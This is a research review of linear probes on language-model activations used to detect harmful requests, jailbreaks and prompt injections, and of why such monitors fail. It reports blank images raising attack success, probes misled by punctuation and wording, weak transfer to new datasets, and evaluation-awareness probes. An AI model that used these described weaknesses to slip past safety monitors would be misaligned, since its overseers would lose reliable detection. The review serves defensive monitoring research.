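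| Misleading test set | high | is unnecessary | succeed |

Li and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which cannot distinguish among the first three explanations. More than one may also be true. For instance, an image might both weaken the signal and shift it.

#### An absent or weak signal

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence of a weak signal. It found that harmful text reliably activates the computation behind refusal, while risky combinations of image and text often do not. It computed directions from two sets of activations, one from harmful text that the model refused and one from risky image prompts that it answered. Adding these directions to the model's activations on the risky image prompts made refusal more likely. Directions from some layers had a stronger effect on risky prompts than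 on benign ones.

The model can therefore still refuse when an image is present, but the image prompt often fails to trigger refusal. The activations could still contain information about harm in a form that the refusal computation does not use. The directions are hard to interpret because they combine the difference between refused and answered prompts with the difference between text and images.

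Other results make a complete loss of the signal unlikely. *Spot Risks Before Speaking!* found that activations at the first generated token can be used to identify malicious prompts in vision-language models. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that unsafe prompts produce distinct activation patterns in such models, but that the signal is delayed when the prompt includes an image. A delay would matter for a map of heads, because a head that separates safe from unsafe text might be too early in the network to do the same for images.

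#### A displaced signal

The best evidence for a shift comes from D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. They used the residual stream at the last token, not single heads. They computed a refusal direction from text alone by subtracting the average activation for accepted safe prompts from the average for refused unsafe ones. In Gemma 3 4B, activations for both safe and unsafe images pointed strongly towards refusal.

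They then gave the model images filled with random colours, averaged the activations and subtracted this average from the activations for all other images. After this correction, the activations for unsafe images pointed towards refusal and those for safe images towards acceptance. The separation between the two groups increased in all three models they analysed.

Subtracting the same vector from every activation cannot change how far apart safe and unsafe images lie along the refusal direction. The separation increased because D'Incà and colleagues measured it by cosine similarity, which divides by the length of each activation. A large component that all images share lengthens every activation, which shrinks the differences between cosines. Safe and unsafe images were therefore probably apart along the text direction before the correction, as the displacement explanation predicts.

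When D'Incà and colleagues strengthened the refusal direction in Molmo2 without the correction, the model refused 99.2% of safe images. With the correction, it refused 7.3% of safe images and 68.1% of unsafe ones.

If images shift LLaVA's heads towards refusal in the same way, probes trained on text would label nearly every image prompt unsafe. Their accuracy would then be about 50% if MultiSet is balanced but close to 100% if it contains only unsafe prompts, which is another reason its make-up matters.

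Experiments with blank images show a related effect on behaviour. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that attaching a blank canvas to harmful requests raised the attack success rate (the share of requests the model answers harmfully) from 48% to 81% in Pixtral-12B. It also cites an earlier study that reported a 28-point increase for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model that Li and colleagues probed.

Other models reacted differently to a blank image. Three commercially hosted models became stricter, while a fourth and two models with openly available weights did not change. Because a blank image carries no information about the request, these results are consistent with a shift whose direction and size depend on the model. They don't prove it, since a blank image could also weaken the signal.

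#### A signal along other directions

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that models represent harmful images in a more complex way than harmful text. For both images and text, they found the directions in a layer's activations that best separate harmful from safe examples, then removed those directions and measured how much less often the model refused.

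In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing five text directions lowered the refusal rate by 5 percentage points, and removing 100 lowered it by only 7. For images, removing five directions lowered it by 33 points, and removing 50 lowered it by 53. The paper concludes that about five directions capture text safety, while at least 50 are needed to capture visual safety. If so, a probe trained on text could miss most of what distinguishes safe from unsafe images.

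Accounting for the effect of removing random directions weakens the contrast. Removing five random directions lowered refusal of harmful images by 11 points, and removing 50 lowered it by 25. The effect beyond chance therefore grew only from 22 points with five directions to 28 with 50. For text, the effect beyond chance was at most 5 points with up to 100 directions, which provides little basis for an estimate.

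Text and image safety also share some mechanisms. Li, Zhang and colleagues identified individual neurons that contribute to refusing harmful text, and switching them off also reduced refusal of harmful images paired with a neutral question by 20 points on average. A probe trained on text could therefore partly transfer to images, depending on whether it detects harm itself or the model's move towards refusal.

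#### A misleading test set

The same study gives reasons to doubt the test data. Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that benchmarks often pair harmful images with harmful text, so researchers can't tell which one a model reacts to. They combined eight image conditions with three kinds of written query and tested ten models. Five of the models refused harmful queries more than 90% of the time, whatever the image. Nine of the ten refused fewer than 26% of the prompts that paired a harmful image with a safe, unrelated query.

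InternVL3.5-8B also refused more often when the image contained harmful text. With a neutral query that asked for the steps of the activity shown, it refused 89% of the prompts with pictures of harmful text and 58% of those with harmful pictures. A probe trained on text might similarly do well when the harm is in the written request but badly when it is in the picture. A single accuracy figure for both kinds of prompt would hide any such difference.

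The label "unsafe" can also mean different things in text and image datasets. In a text dataset, it describes what the user asks for, but in VLGuard, Zong and colleagues apply it to prompts with a harmful image even if the text is harmless. A probe trained to detect harmful requests may therefore be marked wrong for correctly classifying such a request as harmless.

Existing datasets would allow a better test. The VLGuard test set has 558 safe images, each with one safe and one unsafe instruction. Both classes contain the same images, so a probe can separate them only by the instruction. The classes are also equal in size, so accuracy and AUROC can be interpreted as usual. Elsewhere in their paper, Li and colleagues used safe image prompts from VLGuard's training set to compute their corrections. For harm in the picture itself, Li, Zhang and colleagues provide 2,417 harmful and 2,417 safe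 images, all with the same neutral query. If text-trained probes had a high AUROC on the VLGuard prompts but not on these images, that would mean they still classify written requests correctly when an image is present and miss only the harm in the picture.

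## Transfer to unseen text datasets

Even without images, probes often do worse on text from a new source than on their training datasets. The size of the drop varies widely between studies. On harmful requests from HarmBench, one probe caught 43% and another detector caught 98.5%. Most of this evidence comes from probes on the residual stream, which read a whole layer at once. Only the *AISA* results and Li and colleagues' transfer of probes from one text set to another concern single heads.

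### Why a random split overstates performance

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) points out that every AdvBench request ends in a full stop, while almost no Alpaca instruction ends in a punctuation mark. A classifier that uses only this mark separates the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99. If a researcher mixes the datasets and sets aside a random fifth for testing, the classifier still scores very well because the test prompts follow the same pattern. It would miss every HarmBench request, because those have no final punctuation.

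Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting anything. Wei and colleagues used the same two datasets to map heads in Llama2-7B-chat. If they kept the punctuation, a head that detected only the full stop could have scored well.

Datasets also differ in length, topic, format and tone, and leave-one-dataset-out testing addresses such differences together, since nobody can list them all in advance. A feature that only identifies the left-out dataset can't help the probe classify its instructions, because no training example linked that feature to a label.

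Some papers still test probes only on prompts from the same sources as the training prompts. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained neural-network probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them this way. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that were unsafe, were 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS-2.

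In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared the two kinds of test on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The unsafe prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other material that an AI agent processes. The probes used logistic regression on the residual stream.

| Model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
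|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four models differ by up to nine points on the stricter test, although they look equally good as sources for a detector on the random split. Results for single datasets vary even more. On Llama, accuracy on one set of prompt injections and ordinary prompts fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the probe had not been trained on that set, but accuracy on another mixed set fell by only about one point. Probes on Llama caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, while probes on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

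### The search for a cause

Single-class datasets may explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Eleven of the 17 test sets (Fomin merged two of the original 18) contained only one class, so an example's source determined its label. But five datasets with both classes still showed an average gap of 12.5 points.

Fomin then looked for individual shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes each activation with a few features from a very large set. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the classifier, 14 lost at least half their weight when a particular dataset was left out of training. Removing all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features supplied the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

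A classifier trained on the activations identified a prompt's source dataset 89% of the time. However, removing the 16 directions that best identified the source lowered the safety probe's score on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify the source seem to carry some information about safety too, which makes it hard to remove the source information without losing some of the safety information. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight or training a network to hide the source, and the best gained 0.7 points.

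Part of the gap may come from how Fomin calculated the overall AUROC, which pools the scores of 17 probes, one for each left-out dataset. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. Pooling can't explain the whole gap, because the AUROC within a single left-out dataset was as low as 0.655, on instructions hidden in emails, code and tables.

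### Class averages and fitted boundaries

Llorente-Saguer obtained much better transfer with a simpler method and less data. The simplest version, called difference-in-means, takes the average activation of unsafe prompts, m₁, and that of safe prompts, m₀, and computes the direction from one to the other:

w = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

The score of a new prompt with activation a is w · a. With 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions, this gave a mean AUROC of 0.975 across 12 small models from four families. A second version starts from w and adjusts it to maximise a smooth approximation of AUROC, the average of sigmoid(w · (a₁ − a₀)) over all pairs of an unsafe activation a₁ and a safe activation a₀. This raised the mean AUROC to 0.982.

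The table shows the AUROC of the adjusted direction for each pairing of unsafe and safe prompts.

| Unsafe prompts | Safe prompts from Alpaca | Safe prompts from XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

Only the pairings of HarmBench or JailbreakBench with XSTest use unseen datasets for both the harmful and the safe prompts. Surprisingly, the probes do better on these than on the pairings with Alpaca, even though XSTest's safe prompts are designed to sound harmful. Sentence form may have helped the probes separate them, since XSTest consists largely of questions, while the two harmful sets mostly use commands.

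The same models also yield more than one usable direction. The main results used the highest value of each activation entry across all tokens of the prompt. Using the last template token instead gave a direction about 73 degrees away from the one found with maxima on the same templated prompts. Each direction still worked well on the activations used to find the other, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99, so a direction that transfers well may not be the one the model uses.

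Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, tested whether class averages transfer better than fitted boundaries, using seven safety benchmarks and nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their method scores every layer by distance to the class averages, by distance to the nearest training examples, and by a fitted linear boundary. It then summarises these scores in 39 numbers for a final classifier.

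| Method | AUROC, same benchmarks | AUROC, left-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted boundary, best single layer | 0.941 | 0.842 |
| Class averages, all layers | 0.911 | 0.889 |
| Fitted boundaries, all layers | 0.954 | 0.889 |
| *Geometry-Lite* | 0.955 | 0.898 |

The two columns are not fully comparable, because the first merges prompts from all seven benchmarks and a probe can score higher by picking up on differences between them. The comparison between methods is more informative. Class averages started much lower but lost only two points, while the best single layer lost ten.

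Sim and Park also measured how far apart the two classes were relative to the spread within each class. On the training benchmarks, fitted boundaries separated the classes about 2.6 times as strongly as class averages did. On left-out benchmarks, the fitted boundaries kept 43% of their separation on average, whereas class averages kept all of theirs. A boundary in thousands of dimensions can fit many small regularities of the training mixture, which an average has less freedom to do.

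Fomin's results show that this advantage is not universal. A classifier based on distances to the class averages reached 76% accuracy on left-out datasets, compared with 82% for logistic regression, and did far worse on some injected instructions. It also rescaled the distances by the variation in each direction, so it was less simple than Llorente-Saguer's method. Averages may work best when unsafe prompts resemble each other, as direct requests for harmful help tend to.

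### Sixteen heads on eight new datasets

Song and colleagues built the 16-head *AISA* detector on their ALL-4 mixture, then tested it on eight datasets outside that mixture. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Test dataset | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | unsafe | 99.8% |
| OKTest | safe | 99.0% |
| HarmBench | unsafe | 98.5% |
| SorryBench | unsafe | 96.7% |
| Llama3Jailbreaks | both | 96.6% |
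| XSTest | both | 92.9% |
| WildGuardTest | both | 89.1% |
| AEGIS-2 | both | 72.2% |

The detector averages 93% on the unseen datasets, compared with 89% on held-out prompts from ALL-4, its training mixture. The unseen datasets were mostly easier than ALL-4, so these results show that the detector works on other sources, but not how much performance it loses when moved to them.

Results on AEGIS-2 give a rough idea of that loss. The probe that Khatri and colleagues trained on this dataset had an F1 of 84%, or about 84% accuracy if the classes are balanced. The *AISA* detector, which was not trained on AEGIS-2, scored about 12 points lower. The comparison is loose because Khatri and colleagues used a large neural network on a whole layer, while *AISA* uses small linear probes on heads.

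Song and colleagues acknowledge that their test datasets may not be fully independent of the training data. OKTest contains harmless prompts that look harmful, as does PHTest, a larger collection that supplied some of the training prompts. Automatic jailbreaks are often built from AdvBench requests, and ALL-4 includes nine types of automatic jailbreak.

The paper attributes about half of the method's success to its training data. Every trainable detector in the comparison did better on average when trained on ALL-4 than on AEGIS-2, although ALL-4 has less than half as many prompts. ALL-4 includes plain and disguised requests, as well as ordinary safe prompts and safe prompts that sound alarming.

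### Why results on the same benchmark differ

Four of these studies use HarmBench, which makes it possible to see why their results differ. In one of them, *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin also left out one dataset at a time. The last column gives either the AUROC or the share of HarmBench requests that the probe flagged.

| Study | What it reads | HarmBench requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
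| Fomin | whole layer, Llama-3.1-8B | 400 | 43% flagged |
| *Prompted to Discriminate* | whole layer, Llama-3.1-8B | 400 | AUROC 0.81 |
| Llorente-Saguer | whole layer, 12 small models | 200 | AUROC 0.96, against Alpaca |
| Song and colleagues | 16 heads, Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 98.5% flagged |

The first two rows come from the same layer of the same model and from nearly the same kind of probe. The probe scored HarmBench requests above safe prompts about four times out of five, but more than half of the HarmBench requests scored below the threshold of 0.5. Accuracy at a fixed threshold can be poor even when much of the ranking is preserved, as can also happen when an image shifts the activations. In Fomin's data, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another, and nobody can choose it in advance for a source they have not seen.

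Differences in training data probably explain much of the contrast with Song and colleagues. Only about 2% of Fomin's unsafe prompts come from AdvBench and HarmBench, the two collections of direct harmful requests. Leaving out HarmBench still leaves AdvBench as the main example of this type, while removing both lowers accuracy on them from 71% to 45%. In ALL-4, about 40% of the unsafe training prompts are plainly worded harmful requests, so the *AISA* detector was trained on the kind of prompt that HarmBench contains.

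Studies that use the same dataset also differ in which unsafe prompts they take from it. Fomin used 400 HarmBench prompts, some of which come with a passage of context, while Llorente-Saguer used only the 200 standard ones. The studies also differ in what they count as unsafe. A hidden instruction to forward an email is malicious because of who wrote it and where it appears, even if the same words would be harmless coming from the user. There is little reason to expect a probe trained on requests for weapons to recognise such an instruction.

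Scores can also be lower when a dataset's labels depend on information the probe isn't given. BeaverTails was among the hardest left-out benchmarks for Sim and Park, with an AUROC of 0.76. Khatri and colleagues note that its labels describe whether an answer was harmful. A probe that is given only the prompt has no information about which answer followed.

The best token to read also depends on the kind of attack. Moving Fomin's probe from the end of the user's message to the last template token raised its accuracy on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but lowered it on email injections from 71% to 29%. This would make sense if the later position mainly reflects an upcoming refusal, since a model may refuse a direct request but fail to detect an injection.

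Because of these differences, it is unclear whether probes on heads transfer better than probes on whole layers. A probe on one head has far fewer weights to memorise a dataset with, but choosing heads by their accuracy on the training sources could favour heads that respond to features specific to those sources. Training the *AISA* detector and a residual-stream probe on the same datasets, leaving out one at a time for testing, would separate the effect of the heads from that of the training data.

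### Recall at a low false positive rate

A monitor needs a low false positive rate because unsafe requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are unsafe. A probe that catches 80% of them with a false positive rate of 1% raises 80 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 7% of its alarms are correct. With a false positive rate of 5%, less than 2% would be.

Recall, the share of unsafe prompts caught, can be low at such a threshold even when the AUROC is high. Llorente-Saguer's two directions differ by less than one point in AUROC, but at a false positive rate of 1% the adjusted direction catches 80% of unsafe prompts and the plain one 71%. ShieldGemma, a separate safety model with nine billion parameters, has an AUROC of 0.94 on the same prompts but catches only 30%. A direction fitted on the base version of Gemma-3 and applied to the instruction-tuned version still had an AUROC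 of 0.92. Its recall was 17.5%, compared with 75% for a direction fitted on the tuned version.

Detection rates at a 1% false positive rate are less certain than AUROC. Llorente-Saguer's evaluation contains 750 safe prompts, so the seven or eight highest-scoring ones determine the threshold. The detection rates are also optimistic, because the researcher sets the threshold on the test prompts. In deployment, an operator has to set it on earlier data, and a change in the requests can move the actual false positive rate well away from 1%.

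Recall is often much lower on new sources. On the three hardest left-out benchmarks, *Geometry-Lite* caught 29% of unsafe prompts at a false positive rate of 5%, while its component that uses only class averages caught 37.5%. Fomin's probe caught 64% of direct harmful requests at a false positive rate of 3%, compared with 97% for Llama Guard, a model trained specifically to moderate conversations. The probe caught more injected instructions than Llama Guard, 60% compared with 27%.

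### Asking the model to classify the prompt

David and Fomin tried to improve transfer by adding a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to start its reply by stating whether the input is malicious or benign. The probe reads the residual stream at the end of this instruction, and the system discards the instruction before the model writes its real reply.

The researchers used 13 benchmarks and three model families. Nine of the benchmarks contain unsafe prompts, and the researchers ranked each benchmark's unsafe prompts against the same pool of safe prompts. This let them calculate an AUROC even for benchmarks without safe examples, and it kept differences between safe sets from distorting the comparison.

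The suffix raised the mean AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe already did well. The gains were similar (3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points) when the suffix used the meaningless labels A and B instead of "malicious" and "benign", so the improvement in ranking doesn't depend on naming harm in the suffix.

At a strict threshold the labels do matter, as the averages for Llama show.

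| Suffix | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.898 | 31% |
| Read the message carefully | 0.893 | 22% |
| Classify as A or B | 0.934 | 22% |
| Classify as malicious or benign | 0.936 | 51% |

With the meaningless labels, the probe ranks prompts better overall but catches fewer unsafe ones at this threshold. The highest-scoring safe prompts determine recall here but have little influence on AUROC. Both versions improved recall, by 18 and 24 points on Gemma and by about four points each on Qwen.

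To test the suffix's effect, David and Fomin computed a difference-in-means direction from all but one source of attacks and tested it on the remaining source. Adding the suffix raised the AUROC on Gemma from 0.74 to about 0.93. A classification suffix also made the directions from different sources nearly coincide, whereas they were nearly at right angles without a suffix.

This transfer between sources improved with any suffix, including an irrelevant fact about the ocean, so the improvement does not depend on asking for a classification. It may explain part of the trained probe's gain on Gemma, but not the larger gain on Llama, where the direction already transferred with an AUROC of 0.93 and barely changed.

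### Longer inputs and other changes in use

The prompts in most of these datasets are short, while deployed models also receive documents and long conversations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to test probes for requests that could help with cyberattacks. The probes read the residual stream in a middle layer. The researchers trained them on short prompts and conversations, but not on long inputs, because including those would have raised training costs more than tenfold.

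Existing probe designs transferred poorly to long inputs. A probe that averages scores over tokens can miss a harmful passage when the rest of the prompt is long. For example, if 50 harmful tokens each score +4 and all the others score −1, the average is +1.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens, and a probe with a threshold of zero flags it. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is −0.975, and the probe misses the same passage. Probes that learn how much weight to give each token raised too many false alarms on long inputs.

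Kramár and colleagues got better results by taking the highest token score along each of several learned directions and adding these maxima. This largely solved the problem of length, but broad transfer also required varied training data. Jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained only partly solved, and the new designs did little against attackers who adapt to the probe. Google uses probes based on this work in Gemini. Sending the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores to a full language model gave fewer errors than using either one alone, though the error margins were wide.

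Reading only the last token avoids averaging, but it relies on the model having gathered everything relevant there. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares last-token probes with probes that use every token on a related task, recognising high-stakes conversations. All the probes scored 0.20 to 0.28 lower on a new set of conversations than on their own test data. On the new set, the probes that used every token scored 0.74 to 0.77, and the last-token probes scored about 0.69. The per-head safety probes described so far read the last token, and their good results on new text come mainly from single prompts rather than long conversations.

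## Tests of whether probes read harm or wording

A probe that fails on a new dataset may have relied on wording that the new prompts lack, but the failure doesn't show which wording. Wang and colleagues looked for it by rewriting prompts, and concluded that probes mostly respond to phrasing and alarming words rather than harm. Their probes used the residual stream at the last token of the last layer, not individual heads. Most were support vector machines, which choose the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

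### The failure that prompted the tests

Wang and colleagues trained probes on pairs of datasets, one harmful and one harmless, and held back a fifth of the prompts for testing. Accuracy exceeded 98% for every pair. They then trained probes on Alpaca and one harmful dataset, and tested them on datasets not used in training. Dolly, the harmless test dataset, contains everyday instructions. The table gives the range across seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

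| Harmful training set | Dolly, judged safe | HarmBench, judged unsafe | AdvBench, judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 79–88% | 10.5–30.5% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 89–95% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15% |

Probes did not transfer better in larger models. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set, the probe caught 42% of AdvBench in Llama 3.1 8B and 17% in Llama 3.1 70B.

If a probe flags few prompts from HarmBench or AdvBench, which contain only unsafe prompts, it may not detect harm in them, or their scores may only have shifted below the threshold, as can happen when an image is added. If the threshold were the only problem, the probe should still flag harmful requests more often than harmless ones, such as Dolly's instructions. But in nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, it flagged HarmBench requests less often than Dolly instructions.

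The published figures also allow a rough estimate of AUROC. If the scores for both datasets are normally distributed with the same spread, then

AUROC ≈ Φ((z(u) − z(s)) / √2)

where u is the share of unsafe prompts flagged, s is the share of safe prompts flagged, and z is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative normal distribution. For AdvBench against Dolly, the estimates run from 0.23 to 0.73. A better threshold would rescue some accuracy at the upper end of this range, but at the lower end the probe ranks most pairs the wrong way round.

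Sentence form may explain part of this. The prompts in ForbiddenQuestions are questions, while those in AdvBench, HarmBench and Alpaca are mostly commands. A probe that had learned to separate questions from commands would put HarmBench on the same side as Alpaca. Llorente-Saguer's direction transferred well from AdvBench to HarmBench, both of which use commands. But Dolly also contains many questions, and the probes accepted most of its prompts, so sentence form can't be the only cue.

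### Rewriting the prompts

To test how accurately prompts can be classified from wording alone, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on the same mixtures of datasets. Such a classifier counts how often each word, or each sequence of two or three words, occurs in each class, and combines the resulting probabilities as if the words were independent. Its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most mixtures. Wording is therefore enough to classify these datasets accurately, but this doesn't show that the probes rely on wording, since two classifiers can agree on nearly every prompt and still use different information.

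The next test examines the probes themselves. GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each unsafe request with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. The paper gives this pair:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | How to make a bomb |
| Rewritten | How to make a bread |

A probe that detects harm should label the rewritten requests safe. Probes trained on the original requests and either Alpaca or Dolly labeled only 8% to 37% of the rewritten requests safe.

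GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites from AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes now labelled 83% to 100% of the paraphrases safe. Since the requests were harmless before and after paraphrasing, the change in wording must have caused the difference. In a last test, the probes flagged as unsafe 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts.

The rewriting test is much better evidence than the word counts because it removes the harm and keeps the form, but it doesn't show that the probes are insensitive to harm. Every training prompt with this kind of phrasing was unsafe, so the training data couldn't show where the threshold between harmful and harmless prompts of this kind should be. If harmful requests scored around +4 and their harmless rewrites around +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, a probe with a threshold of zero would flag 84% of the rewrites. Yet the harmful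 request would score higher than the rewrite in 98% of pairs. Wang and colleagues report no AUROC between originals and rewrites. They plot the activations along the two directions of greatest variation, and the two groups overlap there, but a direction that separates them may account for too little of the total variation to appear in the plot.

The paper also reports no results for harmful requests paraphrased in the same way. If the probes had accepted those too, they would clearly have been responding mainly to phrasing, whereas flagging them would have indicated a response to harm as well as phrasing.

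Some rewrites may also be less harmless than intended. GPT-4o's instructions were to choose words that resemble the originals in sound or form, with "lauder clothes" as an example replacement for "launder money". A phrase like that could look like a misspelled harmful request.

Wang and colleagues checked whether their choice of layer or classifier mattered. After training on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval, probes on three models detected 23% to 33% of AdvBench using the first layer, 32% to 46% using the middle layer and 34% to 43% using the last. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the support vector machine on the rewritten requests, classifying 23% to 30% of them as safe. Models without safety training gave similar results. These checks make it unlikely that one particular setting caused the failure, but they don't rule out that some individual heads do better.

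When asked to answer yes or no on whether a prompt was harmful, three models were correct for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets. Llama-3.1-8B recognised 99.5% of HarmBench prompts as harmful this way, whereas the probe trained on its activations using ForbiddenQuestions caught 7.5%. Wang and colleagues infer that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use this knowledge. That may be right, and it fits the finding in *Prompted to Discriminate* that adding a request to classify improved transfer. But Wang and colleagues do not report the models' answers for the rewritten prompts, where a model that relied on wording would have made mistakes.

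### Comparing probes with word counts

In other datasets too, wording is often enough to identify harmful text. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier based on word frequencies detected toxic messages and jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examined the weights of a similar classifier for model outputs and found that it relied on a tutorial-like style, similar to the phrasing that misled Wang and colleagues' probes.

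A fairer comparison needs prompts whose words don't reveal the label. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. The probes were logistic regressions on the residual stream of four base models, averaged over the last eight tokens. Tsatsos divided XSTest into eight groups, each with one or two kinds of safe prompt and their unsafe counterparts, and tested each group with a probe trained on the other seven. The probe therefore could not succeed by memorising the words that distinguish a particular pair.

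| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Best text-only classifier | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Probes, four models | 0.88–0.93 | 0.67–0.84 |

OR-Bench contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, and none of them were in the training data. The probes' advantage over text alone remained clear for one model but nearly disappeared for another. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, which suggests that they partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful. At a threshold where they caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, they caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

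The XSTest results are evidence that probes do more than count words. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged many of XSTest's safe prompts, but Wang and colleagues had trained them on ordinary harmless instructions, while Tsatsos trained on safe prompts that contained alarming words.

However, a probe can beat a word-count classifier and still depend on vocabulary rather than harm. A word-count classifier trained on 400 prompts can't use words that don't occur in them. The language model has learned from a huge amount of text that "murder" and "stab" are related, so a probe on its activations can respond to many related alarming words after training on a few.

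*The Illusion of Intent* removes the most telling words from the test prompts. Across several models, the AUROC of the probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, which the paper treats as a collapse that shows the probes relied on keywords. However, an AUROC below 0.10 means that a harmless prompt outscored a harmful one in more than 90% of pairs, so the activations still separated the classes, but in the opposite direction. A probe that had lost its information would score about 0.5, so removing the words probably introduced or exposed another cue that made harmless prompts score higher.

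### Training on matched pairs

If a probe relies on wording because wording predicts the label, better training data might prevent this. One method is to write a harmless counterpart to every harmful prompt. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a separate moderation model and not a probe, requires each counterpart to stay on the same topic, keep as much of the sensitive vocabulary as possible, and have a legitimate purpose. Its source pool contains about 156,000 such counterparts.

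Filtering is an alternative when writing pairs takes too much work. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started with 161,430 harmful prompts and repeatedly kept the half that a word-frequency classifier was worst at telling from harmless ones. This removes cues that the classifier can use, but may leave others, such as sentence structure.

The most detailed test of matched training comes from *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026), which studied probes that look for prompt injections in what an AI agent has just read. The harmless examples in the usual evaluation come from other moments of the same conversations. In this evaluation, a classifier without access to the model reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 using only seven numbers about the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts.

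Kale and Vishwanath therefore added two kinds of harmless example to the training data. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injected text. A "look-alike" has the formatting of the attack but contains a harmless notice. They also added attacks without the formatting, so that the classifier could not infer the label from formatting alone. The table shows median results over six models for the same type of linear classifier trained with and without these additions. The training data included no examples from the "new" applications.

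| Measure | Familiar applications, standard data | Familiar, matched data | New applications, standard data | New, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, attack against clean twin | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Clean twins flagged | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Unformatted attacks flagged | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

In familiar applications, matched data improved the probe in nearly every respect. In new ones, false alarms fell sharply, but so did the detection of unformatted attacks, and the ranking of attacks against their twins hardly changed. Part of the apparent gain therefore came from the probe giving lower scores in general. However, when the threshold was set to flag 1% of normal content from the training applications, matched training raised the share of successful attacks caught in new applications from 69% to 82%, although results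 varied considerably between models.

The first column also shows that a probe can flag most harmless twins and still rank them well below the attacks. The same could be true of the rewritten requests in Wang and colleagues' study.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied form and purpose separately to study probes meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from an ordinary user. A probe trained the usual way, on benchmark questions and casual chats, misclassified 94.5% of user requests as tests when they were rewritten as benchmark questions. It detected none of the casually worded test prompts. Training on all four combinations of form and purpose cut the misclassification rate to 7.2% and raised detection of casually worded tests to 100%. Devbunova measured this on held-out prompts from the same four collections, so the probe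 could still have learned to recognise the collections. The experiment shows that a probe can stop relying on format, but not that it would work on prompts from a new source.

There is less evidence for harmful requests. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that training on pairs with shared vocabulary substantially improved results on other such pairs, but calls this a preliminary pilot. The probes that Tsatsos trained on XSTest did clearly worse on OR-Bench, and the study did not train a probe on unmatched prompts for comparison. So matched pairs can reduce false alarms, but whether they improve transfer to new kinds of harmful request remains largely untested.

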